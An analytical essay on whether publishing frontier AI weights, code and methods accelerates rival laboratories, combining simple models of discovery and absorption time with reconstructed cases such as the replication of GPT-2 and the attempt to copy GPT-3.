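# Publishing frontier AI weights and methods: does it speed up rivals, or do they already know?

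## What laboratories publish, who their rivals are, and what is claimed

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each new model, a company must decide how much to make public. It can put the model online for anyone to download, describe in a paper how it built the model, sell access without explaining its methods, or keep everything private. Critics of openness worry that publication helps competitors, particularly Chinese ones, catch up. Those who publish often reply that competitors gain little because they already know the methods or would soon work them out.

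The claim that rivals already know what a laboratory publishes could be true for some competitors but not others, and for a paper but not a downloadable model.

### What there is to publish

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train it, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch so that later predictions are a little better. The final weights are saved as a file. The data, the code and the many failed experiments behind that file stay with the developer unless it publishes them too.

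Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that this run cost at least $4.6 million. For frontier models in 2023, it gives compute costs of $10–100 million, with projections of $1–10 billion in the following years.

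| Published item | What it lets a rival do | What the rival still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| News that something works | Commit money to a goal that someone has shown to be reachable | Method, data, compute |
| Paper | Follow the method and skip some dead ends | Working code, data, compute, people who can fill the gaps |
| Training code | Repeat the training procedure | Data, compute |
| Training data | Skip the collecting and cleaning | Method, compute |
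| Weights | Run the model, adapt it, look inside it | Hardware to run it on, and the recipe for a better one |
| Access through an interface | Put questions to the model and collect the answers | Nearly everything else |

Weights are the quickest to use. Anyone who has them and the model's basic design needs only a short program to run the model, and Seger and colleagues point out that outsiders can easily write one. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for a task of their own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) that users can host such a model privately, pay only for the computing, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or retire it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, stresses that the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released. However,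 the weights do not include an account of how they were produced.

A paper explains a method, but a reader who wants the model still has to pay to train it. When Meta released LLaMA in early 2023, it published the code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved. Anyone else who wanted the model would have had to train one, and few organisations had the computing power for that. About a week later, someone leaked the weights, and outsiders could use the model without paying for the training.

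Turning a general idea into a finished model file requires many small details, such as the best settings for a training run or the code that cleans and labels the data. Seger and colleagues say that having such details makes a model much easier to reproduce. A rival may well know the idea but not these details, and the claim that "they already know how to do this" can obscure the difference.

"Open source" is used loosely. Meta applied it to Llama 2, even though the licence barred people from using the model's outputs to train other large language models. The more exact term "open weights" means that the trained numbers are available to download, whatever else the developer holds back.

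### How it spreads, and to whom

Diffusion is the spread of models, code, data and know-how from one developer to others, by any route. Open publication means that a developer puts something where anyone can get it. Replication means that a rival builds its own version of a particular model from scratch, usually with a paper as its guide. Incremental research means changing a known method a little to get a result that is as good or better. Multiple discovery means that two developers reach the same idea independently, often because both have read the same earlier work.

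Even when a laboratory publishes nothing, rivals can learn from it through distillation, staff moves and theft. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies also do this with their own models. Meta told Fortune that its new Glimmer models were distilled from its larger Muse Spark (*Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz emphasizes*, 2026). Employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Theft covers hacking, bribery and simply copying files.

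The rivals differ as much as the routes. Another leading laboratory has the staff and computing power to use a new technique almost at once, so whether publication speeds it up depends on whether it already had the technique. It may not have, because the field is wide, discoveries are unpredictable, and even the leading company is unlikely to make all of them first.

A follower with less compute is in a different position. The best-known example is DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, its chief executive Liang Wenfeng estimated that the best Chinese work needed about twice the computing power of the best international work because of weaker model design and training, and twice again because it got less out of its data, making about four times the compute for the same result. A published technique that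 closes part of such a gap is very useful to a company short of chips, and published weights let it skip the training run altogether. Volunteers and university groups are even further behind, and weights may be the only way they can work with a large model at all.

States are the third kind of rival. A government with little research of its own can still fund a national effort, direct companies, or use an intelligence service to get what it wants. The categories overlap. DeepSeek, for example, is a private follower, but American politicians discuss its progress as China's.

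### The claim that rivals gain little

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* is one of the clearest early statements of the case for release. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the volunteer group in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. A year later, Leahy published the post on the group's blog to answer worries about misuse, as InfoQ (2021) reported.

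Leahy argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when its paper showed that such a model could be built. GPT-3 turned out to be simple in principle, and "the only secret was that it was possible." Anyone with enough money could now scale up the same design, and Leahy said OpenAI itself expected a lead of six months at best. Leahy thought the most dangerous 1% of actors would probably do nearly all the harm and saw no way to keep the technology from well-funded actors, so holding a model back would mainly hinder researchers who wanted to study its safety. The group would still not have released a model of unprecedented size, say a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

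This argument for releasing weights depends on accepting that the paper mattered enormously, so it does not support publishing a new method.

Leahy's evidence was also weaker than his tone suggested. He listed six large models from well-funded developers as proof that others were catching up. Two of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper, so it can't have prompted them. They suggest that some companies were already heading the same way, though with models a tenth of GPT-3's size or less. The volunteers whose success was supposed to show that "just about anyone" could do it had by then trained a model with 6 billion parameters. Their largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, followed in early 2022 and was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

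In the spring of 2023, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked Google memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named its writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer. Sernau thought secrecy was hopeless because Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies, "so we can assume they know everything we know". That claim is about other leading laboratories, the ones that hire Google's researchers. Sernau also described what people outside those laboratories did after LLaMA's weights leaked on 3 March. A cheap fine-tuned version came out of Stanford ten days later, followed within another week by Vicuna, a chatbot trained for $300. If the memo is right on both counts, secrecy between Google and OpenAI achieved little, while the release of one set of weights let people with hardly any money start work they could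 not have begun otherwise.

Liang, whose company publishes its models and papers, said in the 2024 interview that the advantage of closed models is temporary and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. Liang added that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, since its advantage lay in its team. Two years later, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* found that the company was still releasing its models openly, although according to leaked minutes of a July 2026 investor meeting, Liang expected America to keep its lead in capability for now. But Liang also said in the 2024 interview, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost." Liang's example was Nvidia, whose chips are in theory easy to copy but whose position is safe for years because rivals need so long to build a team and catch up. On that view, rivals can know a method in principle and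 still be well behind, and a publication might save them the time and cost of replicating it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, the letter that accompanied Meta's open models in July 2024, that closing American models to keep them from China "will not work" because they could be stolen. He wrote that adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are nowhere near secure enough to stop them. Closing the models would therefore only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. Zuckerberg returned to the contest with China in an essay of August 2026. His argument from theft requires only that rivals can steal what is withheld, not that they already know it. That is plausible for a state with a large intelligence service and much less so for a start-up or a university.

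On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* argued that this was no threat, because the Llama model was ancient and China by then had several models of its own that matched or beat the American open ones. That argument applies to late 2024, but the model dated from early 2023 and may have helped Chinese rivals before they could match it.

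### The case for guarding secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues forcefully for the opposite view in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript released on 4 June 2024 about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do knowledge work at or above the human level. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputes its forecast that AGI would arrive by 2027. The urgency of the manuscript's chapter on secrecy, *Lock Down the Labs*, depends partly on that forecast, but the chapter's central reasoning about methods does not.

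Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of three, each year. Until about 2022 laboratories published nearly all of these advances, which is why open models were "pretty good" in 2024. The leading laboratories have since stopped publishing theirs, so the gap between their models and open ones should widen. If American laboratories can keep their secrets, Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, export controls on chips raise Chinese costs perhaps threefold.

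At a factor of three a year, two years of exclusive progress give about a tenfold advantage and four years about a hundredfold one, assuming the rival discovers nothing independently. A rival who independently made half the progress, counted in orders of magnitude, would still be behind by a factor of ten after four years. The value of secrecy therefore depends heavily on how often others find the same things. Aschenbrenner offers little evidence on that and simply expects American laboratories to be years ahead by default.

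Aschenbrenner partly agrees with the publishers. He concedes in Situational Awareness that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would not help the Chinese government much, though weights would matter a great deal once a model could itself do AI research. He also shares Zuckerberg's low opinion of security at technology companies, but he wants to fix it, whereas Zuckerberg treats it as a reason to stop trying. Aschenbrenner argues that perhaps only dozens of people need the key details of a given breakthrough, that a laboratory could vet and monitor them, and that trading firms already protect secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. However, he thinks companies would need the government's help against a determined state.

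The chapter's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and, at Leo Szilard's urging, reluctantly kept the result unpublished. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement, got it wrong, and ruled graphite out. According to Aschenbrenner, who follows the historian Richard Rhodes, the German project then turned to heavy water and never recovered. This is one case, chosen by someone arguing for secrecy, but it counts against the claim that rivals already know, because the Germans had the idea of using graphite but lacked a correct measurement to check theirs against.

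### What the evidence has to measure

The relevant measure is how much sooner a rival reaches a given capability with a publication than it would have without it. Almost everyone expects rivals to catch up eventually, so neither side can settle the matter by showing that they do. Suppose a follower would have needed eighteen months to match a leader unaided but does so in twelve with the help of a paper. Observers can see the twelve-month lag, but not the six months the paper saved. A paper saves no time for a rival that already had the method or lacks the staff or machines to use it.

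A rival who seems bound to reach a result soon without one particular paper may still be relying on many others. Seger and colleagues note that GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train in 2020, and that an equally good model was in theory available for $450,000 by September 2022. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall and better algorithms for the rest, and laboratories had published many of those algorithms. The question is therefore which rivals a publication helps, and how much sooner they get there than they otherwise would have.

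## The argument's premises and the models that test them

The case that rivals gain little from publication has three steps:

1. Rivals already have the knowledge, or soon will.
2. What holds them back is compute or skill, not information.
3. So publication speeds them up very little.

For a single rival, either of the first two premises would be enough to support the conclusion. But the conclusion covers rivals in general, and the two premises tend to hold for different rivals. OpenAI may well know what Google knows, while a volunteer group with borrowed chips may be unable to act on a paper from either company. Some companies have the engineers and chips to copy a technique within months but have not found it themselves, and both premises are false for them.

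Even if the leading laboratories already know a method, other rivals may not. Sernau's point about departing researchers, for example, applies only to the companies that hire them. Publishing a method that every leading laboratory knows can still save a less advanced rival a year of work.

"Soon" also needs a number. Six months is soon if a rival would need five months to rebuild the technique from the paper, but a long time if an engineer could add it to the next training run within a week.

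Compute is often the main obstacle, but this supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because much of what laboratories publish is about getting more out of the same chips. For a company as short of compute as DeepSeek, a paper on better training has much the same effect as more chips.

A publication is useless to a follower who lacks the compute to run the model or to use the method at the scale where it works. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, released the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommended running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that anyone without such a machine can download the weights but is still far from being able to use them.

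### Who can use a finding but not make it

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). They wrote it after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse, and asked whether publishing AI research helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps those who defend against it. Their "attackers" are mostly fraudsters and propagandists, but the factors that determine what an attacker gains from a paper apply equally well to a competing laboratory.

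One of these factors is counterfactual possession, which means that the attacker would have acquired the knowledge even without the publication. It can come about in three ways:

- The attacker discovers the same thing independently, which depends on who has the expertise and resources.
- Another attacker shares it, so that a single discovery serves many.
- Another researcher publishes it.

Among AI developers, a follower that works something out and releases it openly does for other followers what sharing does among attackers.

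The other factor is how well a would-be user can absorb and apply what is published. They have to notice the work and understand it. The publication may contain everything they need, or using it may require a large further investment in equipment and know-how. Knowledge meant for one purpose may or may not be useful for another, as when the design of a system for detecting machine-written text helps someone evade detection.

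Together, the two factors imply that the benefit of a publication rises and then falls with the reader's ability, because the weakest readers cannot apply it and the strongest would have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". It extends up to very capable laboratories if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and down to amateurs if the publication is ready-made code that takes almost no skill to run.

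A single release can contain several kinds of knowledge, each most useful to different groups. A strong scientific insight most helps a capable group that had nearly reached it. Code is more useful to weaker groups, because strong ones can rewrite it from the paper. Weights matter most to groups that cannot afford the training run. So a laboratory that releases all three may be right that its nearest competitor already had the insight, but the weights can still help a university.

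Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against "cherry-picking the most capable actors". A state might well employ researchers who could do the work unaided, but many other actors could not. They add that a range of actors may be able to rebuild a model from a paper, while very few outside the AI research community could have had the original idea. This is a stronger reason to worry about publishing new methods than about publishing another model built on known ones. However, DeepSeek belongs to that community, so it is much more likely than a propaganda office to discover a method independently. The framework contains no data for estimating how much more likely, and Shevlane and Dafoe describe their analysis as preliminary.

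### Counting the months saved

A simple illustration puts both factors on the same scale. Suppose a rival would need *D* months to discover a technique independently and *A* months to absorb a paper about it. Without the paper, it has the technique after *D* months. With the paper, it has the technique after *D* or *A* months, whichever is shorter, since it may finish its own work before it has made sense of anyone else's. The difference is the acceleration:

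acceleration = max(0, *D* − *A*)

With three months to absorb the paper, the results for three rivals are:

| Months to independent discovery | Has the technique without the paper | Has it with the paper | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 1 | Month 1 | 0 months |
| 6 | Month 6 | Month 3 | 3 months |
| 18 | Month 18 | Month 3 | 15 months |

All three rivals read the same paper with the same skill. A laboratory that talks only to the rival in the top row will correctly conclude that this rival learned nothing from its paper.

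The table overstates the benefit to the slowest rival, because a company that needs eighteen months to find something will usually take longer to absorb it too. If absorbing it takes twelve months, the paper saves the company six, and if it takes twenty, the paper saves nothing. With those adjustments, a rival in the middle can benefit most, as in the Goldilocks zone.

Commey uses the same rule in a mathematical model of when to release weights. An actor can use the capability once it obtains a substitute or gets the released model working, whichever comes first. The time to a substitute is random, with the same chance of success at every moment. Several routes to a substitute can be open at once, including independent development, theft, distillation and someone else's release, and their chances add up.

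The paper saves a rival slightly more time on average when the length of the rival's own search is random. A rival that needs six months on average will sometimes find the method sooner and sometimes search for a year or more, and the paper spares it the long searches. If the rival needs three months to absorb the paper and has the same chance of finding the method at any moment, as Commey assumes, its expected saving is 6 × e^(−3/6), or about 3.6 months. It would be 3 months if the search always took exactly six.

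The model also gives the expected gain at a fixed date. If a rival finds substitutes at a rate λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The rival's expected gain from an immediate release that everyone can use at once is therefore that fraction of the capability's full usefulness. In one of Commey's examples, a slow actor with a rate of 0.2 gains 0.82 of the full usefulness after one year, almost four times the 0.22 gained by a quick actor with a rate of 1.5. The example concerns attackers and defenders, but the formula works for any two rivals.

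A rival that finds substitutes quickly can still gain more from a release than a slow one if it can do much more with the result. In Commey's example, one actor finds substitutes four times as fast as another but gets five times as much use out of the capability, and release adds slightly more to the quick actor (0.68 against 0.61). A leading laboratory that could apply a technique to far larger training runs might therefore benefit noticeably from getting it even a few weeks early.

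These numbers are invented to show the mechanism. Commey lists quantities that nobody has measured, including how long well-equipped actors need to obtain an adequate substitute. Nobody can observe that time once the paper is out, so researchers have to reconstruct it case by case.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Shevlane and Dafoe list publication by others as a route to counterfactual possession. But they tell researchers to leave it out of their decisions, along with the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

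An example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose three laboratories find the same technique and plan to publish it in January, February and March. A follower would need eighteen months from January to find it alone, but only three months to absorb a published paper. If all three publish, the follower has the technique in April. Without the January paper, it would have the technique in May. Removing only the February or the March paper would change nothing. The first laboratory can therefore truthfully say that its paper saved the follower one month, and the other two can say that theirs saved no time. Yet the three papers together saved the follower fifteen months, because if none had been published, it would not have had the technique until July of the following year.

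The best reply is that no laboratory decides for the whole field. If the other two will publish regardless, one month is the right figure for a laboratory's own decision, and by staying silent it would lose the benefits of publishing and gain almost nothing. Commey works out a version of this argument for a state adversary that already has an adequate substitute for the model. Withholding the model then leaves the state as capable as before but takes a tool away from defenders. Withholding makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by others and irreversible harm to outweigh that loss.

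Some developers already reason this way about safety measures. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in February. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the new policy separates what the industry ought to do from what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors. The earlier version had presented some of those industry-wide measures as Anthropic's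 own commitments.

The reply is good advice for a laboratory whose rivals will publish regardless, but they may not. There are only a few frontier laboratories, and they watch each other. Under OpenAI's clause, a release by one developer can loosen another's rules, so a laboratory that treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed may be overlooking its own influence on it. The reply is also about what one laboratory should do, so it doesn't change the finding that, in the example, followers got the technique fifteen months early because laboratories publish.

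Debates about the safety of open weights involve the same disagreement over which baseline to use. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) measures the "marginal risk" of a release, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, but also allows hypothetical baselines, such as a world in which the developer sells access and keeps the weights private. A release that adds little risk compared with existing open models may add a lot compared with restricted access.

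*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. But it says a comparison on release day does not show how much harm could follow, partly because others can fine-tune the model afterwards. A competitor can also build on the weights, so it may gain more than that comparison suggests.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to using existing models as the only baseline. Each release raises the baseline for the next, and nobody can take open weights back, so many small steps could add up to a very large one. The document calls this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". The time that releases save followers can add up in the same way. Twelve releases that each put followers one month ahead of where they would have been can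 save them a year, even though each developer can describe its own contribution as negligible.

### A steady lag fits more than one explanation

If followers trail the leader by roughly the same number of months year after year, it is tempting to conclude either that they are learning everything from the leader or that they don't need to. A model by the economist Li Gan shows why neither conclusion follows. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how two rival powers could agree to pause frontier AI, and for that purpose needs to know how fast the one behind would catch up. The follower in the model advances in two ways:

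follower's progress per month = own research + *d* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The letter *d* (δ in Gan's notation) stands for the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The further behind the follower is, the more it has to learn. Once it catches up, it has to rely on its own research. In the full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as its computing power grows and its AI improves.

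A simplified version, with everything moving at a constant rate, is enough to show the problem. Let the leader advance by *v* units of capability a month and the follower's own research by *a*. The gap *G* grows by *v* each month and shrinks by *a* plus whatever the follower learns:

change in gap per month = *v* − *a* − *dG*

If the gap is large, the follower learns a lot and the gap narrows. If it is small, the follower learns little and the gap widens. It settles where the change is zero:

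steady gap = (*v* − *a*) / *d*

If one unit is a month of the leader's progress, *v* is 1 and the gap equals the lag in months. A follower whose own research advances 0.6 units a month and who closes a tenth of the gap each month settles at (1 − 0.6) / 0.1, or 4 months behind. A follower whose own research advances 0.8 units a month and who closes a twentieth of the gap each month also settles 4 months behind, because (1 − 0.8) / 0.05 is 4.

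| | Own research 0.6, *d* = 0.1 | Own research 0.8, *d* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady lag | 4 months | 4 months |
| Share of progress learned from the leader | 40% | 20% |
| Lag one year after all learning stops | 8.8 months | 6.4 months |
| Time to catch a leader that halts | 5.1 months | 4.5 months |

These two followers have the same lag, but under perfect secrecy one would fall behind twice as fast as the other. An observer therefore cannot infer from a stable lag how much a follower learns from the leader.

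Gan's full model has the same ambiguity over a much wider range. A follower six months behind could be getting 81%, 61%, 41% or none of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up if it had been getting 81% of its progress from the leader, but only 6 if it had been keeping pace through its own research. The difference arises because learning fades as the gap closes, while the follower's own research continues.

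Gan's main estimate, that the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader, assumes that catching up would take about 12 months. The 12 months is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because no frontier leader has yet stopped long enough for anyone to measure it. Gan labels the 81% "model implied, not directly measured," and it is sensitive to the inputs. In a constant-speed version of the model with the same 12 months, the share is 94% if the follower lags by four months and 58% if it lags by eight.

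Changes in the lag over time would be more informative, but they appear slowly. Suppose the follower in the left-hand column suddenly learns half as fast because the leader has stopped publishing. Its lag will eventually double from 4 months to 8, but after six months it is only about 5 months behind. Someone who measured the lag then would wrongly conclude that secrecy had made little difference.

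The equation's single number *d* also combines publications with staff moves, theft and every other route, so even a perfect estimate of it would not isolate the effect of papers or weights. Because learning grows with the gap in the model, whoever is furthest behind learns fastest, which cannot be right for a group that lacks the skill or machines to use what it reads. The model therefore suits a well-funded company a few months behind the leader much better than it suits a university.

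### Cheaper training for everyone, or only for followers

The compute needed for a given result keeps falling, which further complicates the claim that compute holds followers back. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the fall in two stages. The price and speed of chips determine how many calculations a given sum of money buys, and the algorithms determine what level of performance those calculations produce. Training a program to classify images in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

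Better algorithms, which unlike chips can spread through publication, have contributed a great deal to AI progress. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every two years. At those rates, algorithms cut the cost of image recognition by a factor of about six in two years, and hardware cut it by a factor of two.

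Cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which helps the biggest spenders too. Pilz and colleagues consider three developers with large, medium and small budgets. The largest reaches a new capability first, then the medium one, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the largest has moved on to something better. Followers can therefore speed up a great deal without getting closer to the leader.

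That result assumes that every developer gets each improvement at the same time. Pilz and colleagues later drop this assumption, noting that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished advances collect at the leading companies and reach others only through leaks, including staff who change employers, or through independent discovery.

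The effect of publishing a technique depends on whether the leader already uses it. Suppose a leader has nine units of compute, a follower has three, and a new technique triples what each unit achieves. If both first learn the technique from a paper, their effective compute rises from 9 and 3 to 27 and 9, and the leader is still three times ahead. But if the leader was already using the technique in secret, it stays at 27 while the follower rises from 3 to 9, so the leader's advantage falls from ninefold to threefold.

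In this calculation, if the leading laboratories already know a technique, that is a reason against publishing it for anyone who wants to preserve their lead. Publication can then help only those behind them, whereas publishing a technique that is new to everyone helps the leaders too.

Pilz and colleagues point out two situations in which followers catch up regardless of what happens to methods. First, performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget brings no useful improvement and latecomers can match the leaders. Second, a leader can release its weights, which lets others use the model without the compute needed to train it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also says that open weights give smaller developers technology they could not otherwise afford to create, although it lists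 the overall effect on competition as a major evidence gap. However, the largest investors have kept raising their spending on training much faster than anyone else, which widens their lead even as techniques spread.

### The leader's margin

Whether a smaller gap between leader and followers matters depends on what the leader would do with its lead. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that openness about algorithms and code would put more developers close to the front of the race to build superintelligent AI, because they would then differ mainly in their access to compute and data.

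In a tight race, a leader may be unable to pause. Bostrom imagines a developer that has built a very powerful system and needs six more months to design, install and test the means of controlling it. If a less careful competitor is close behind, taking those six months means giving up the lead. The developer would also lose the lead if safeguards made its system worse, for example by slowing it a hundredfold. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

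In the simplified follower equation, a follower that closes a tenth of the gap each month, with its own research at 0.6, trails by 4 months and would catch a halted leader after 5.1, before Bostrom's six months were up. If it closed only a twentieth of the gap each month, it would settle 8 months behind and need 10.2 months to catch up, so the leader could finish its safety work first. A few months' difference in acceleration could therefore determine whether there is time for that work, even though it looks minor when everyone will arrive eventually.

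Bostrom thought that whoever has an idea first keeps a short effective monopoly even after explaining it freely, because copying it takes time and effort. Firms also do original research partly to maintain their ability to understand other people's research, which economists call absorptive capacity. The follower equation separates a follower's own research from what it learns from published work, but a follower that does more research will also learn more from each paper it reads. It could therefore gain more from openness even as it becomes less dependent on it.

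Bostrom also distinguished between one laboratory choosing to be more open and a general rule pushing every laboratory towards openness. A general rule spreads knowledge more widely, but it may also weaken the incentive to invest in research, since nobody can profit for long from a discovery. He found its effect on the speed of progress ambiguous. Openness by a single laboratory mostly avoids that drawback and more plausibly speeds the field up. This complicates Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to imagine every laboratory making the same decision, because universal openness might slow the leaders as well as speed up the followers.

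The effect of publishing also depends on when the dangerous stage of AI begins. Bostrom suggested that if that stage is far enough away, anything published now would probably have "diffused widely anyway" by then. A laboratory could then publish openly at first and stop later. This version of the argument that rivals will soon know requires them to know before the dangerous stage begins. If publication gives a follower a technique fifteen months sooner, it does no harm to the leader's margin when the follower would have had the technique years before the margin mattered, but it does a great deal of harm when the critical period begins within the year.

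*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a very different result about competition by assuming that laboratories publish everything immediately, so all of them reach each level of capability together. A laboratory that works harder advances everyone equally and does not improve its own chance of winning, so it has no reason to race. Each laboratory also takes account of the whole danger that its research creates. With three laboratories, the share of effort going into research falls to 0.06%, compared with 0.33% if only the contest between them disappears.

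Almost any departure from complete openness restores some of the incentive to race. A delay before release gives the publisher a head start as long as the delay, and research outside the common pool gives each laboratory a private reason to hurry. The model also omits foreign rivals, who can read what domestic laboratories publish. A company that releases one AI model but keeps the methods for the next one secret is much closer to Bostrom's tight race than to complete openness.

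## Reconstructed cases: GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first reasoning models

Several kinds of evidence help estimate how much time a publication saved a rival. The dates of rivals' own projects matter because a publication cannot have prompted work that was already under way. The trend before the publication suggests roughly when someone else would have reached the same result. Researchers at rival laboratories can say what changed their plans, if they remember accurately and are free to talk, and their code and papers often show what they borrowed. The estimates still depend heavily on judgment and have very wide margins of error.

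### GPT-2: the weights held back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It published a paper, some code and the smallest version, with 124 million weights, but withheld three larger versions because it worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released these in order of size in May, August and November, the last with 1.5 billion weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, calls this a "staged release".

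In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who would help found EleutherAI a year later, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his own copy of the largest GPT-2 model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Shevlane recounts the project in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation based on 42 interviews. Leahy had never used this type of model before and spent about 200 hours on the work. He thought OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need", and Google lent him computing that he valued at about $43,000. His copy was much worse than the original. Rowan Zellers, who had led a similar project, judged that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had trained it on too little text. Leahy decided against releasing the copy after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced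 AI safe, persuaded him that the field needed a habit of caution before it built anything more dangerous.

On 20 August, OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer science students at Brown University, released one to show that withholding OpenAI's was futile. *OpenGPT-2* argued that if two master's students with no experience of language models could manage it, an "overwhelming number of interested parties" could too. It put the cost of one training run at about $50,000. The students' model generally predicted text slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second largest.

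In September the software company Salesforce released a comparable model with 1.6 billion weights. An OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of such models was one reason OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, motivated people could reproduce the larger ones.

So the students were right that with the paper, the code and a small version already public, keeping the large weights private delayed others by only about six months. But they did not show that anyone would have built the model without OpenAI's publications. They took the design from the paper and followed its method of collecting text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They used OpenAI's program for splitting text into tokens. They adapted their training code from Grover, a model that Zellers's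 team had built in April and May 2019 along the lines of GPT-2. The replication therefore gives a value for *A*, the time needed to absorb a publication, but not for *D*, the time to independent discovery.

The students also used more computing than the $50,000 suggests. According to Shevlane, Google gave them about $500,000 worth for free, which they used for ten training runs, and the best model came from the first. Gokaslan thought that someone frugal who was willing to wait more than a month could replicate the model for under $10,000. Google had a commercial reason to be generous, because its chips were then the easiest to train such a model on and it wanted researchers to notice.

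Better-equipped rivals hardly needed the weights. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. None of them had released a full-size model. The AI companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs said they were following OpenAI's lead, although AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated. The prediction that someone else would publish such a model anyway came true because two students, and then Salesforce, chose to do so after several capable companies had decided against it.

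Solaiman and colleagues say OpenAI did not know before the announcement whether other laboratories would build and publish something similar, or how quickly.

### GPT-3: the method published

OpenAI described GPT-3's method in a paper in May 2020, sold access to the model and kept the weights private. GPT-3 was far harder to copy than GPT-2. Leahy, who soon tried to copy it, told Shevlane that GPT-2 had been a matter of plugging the parts together, and that it usually fitted on a single processor. GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which takes specialised engineering. EleutherAI nearly gave up in December 2020 because Google's free programme could not supply enough chips. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner moving into cloud computing, then offered its own chips in exchange for help testing them, but a global chip shortage delayed the hardware.

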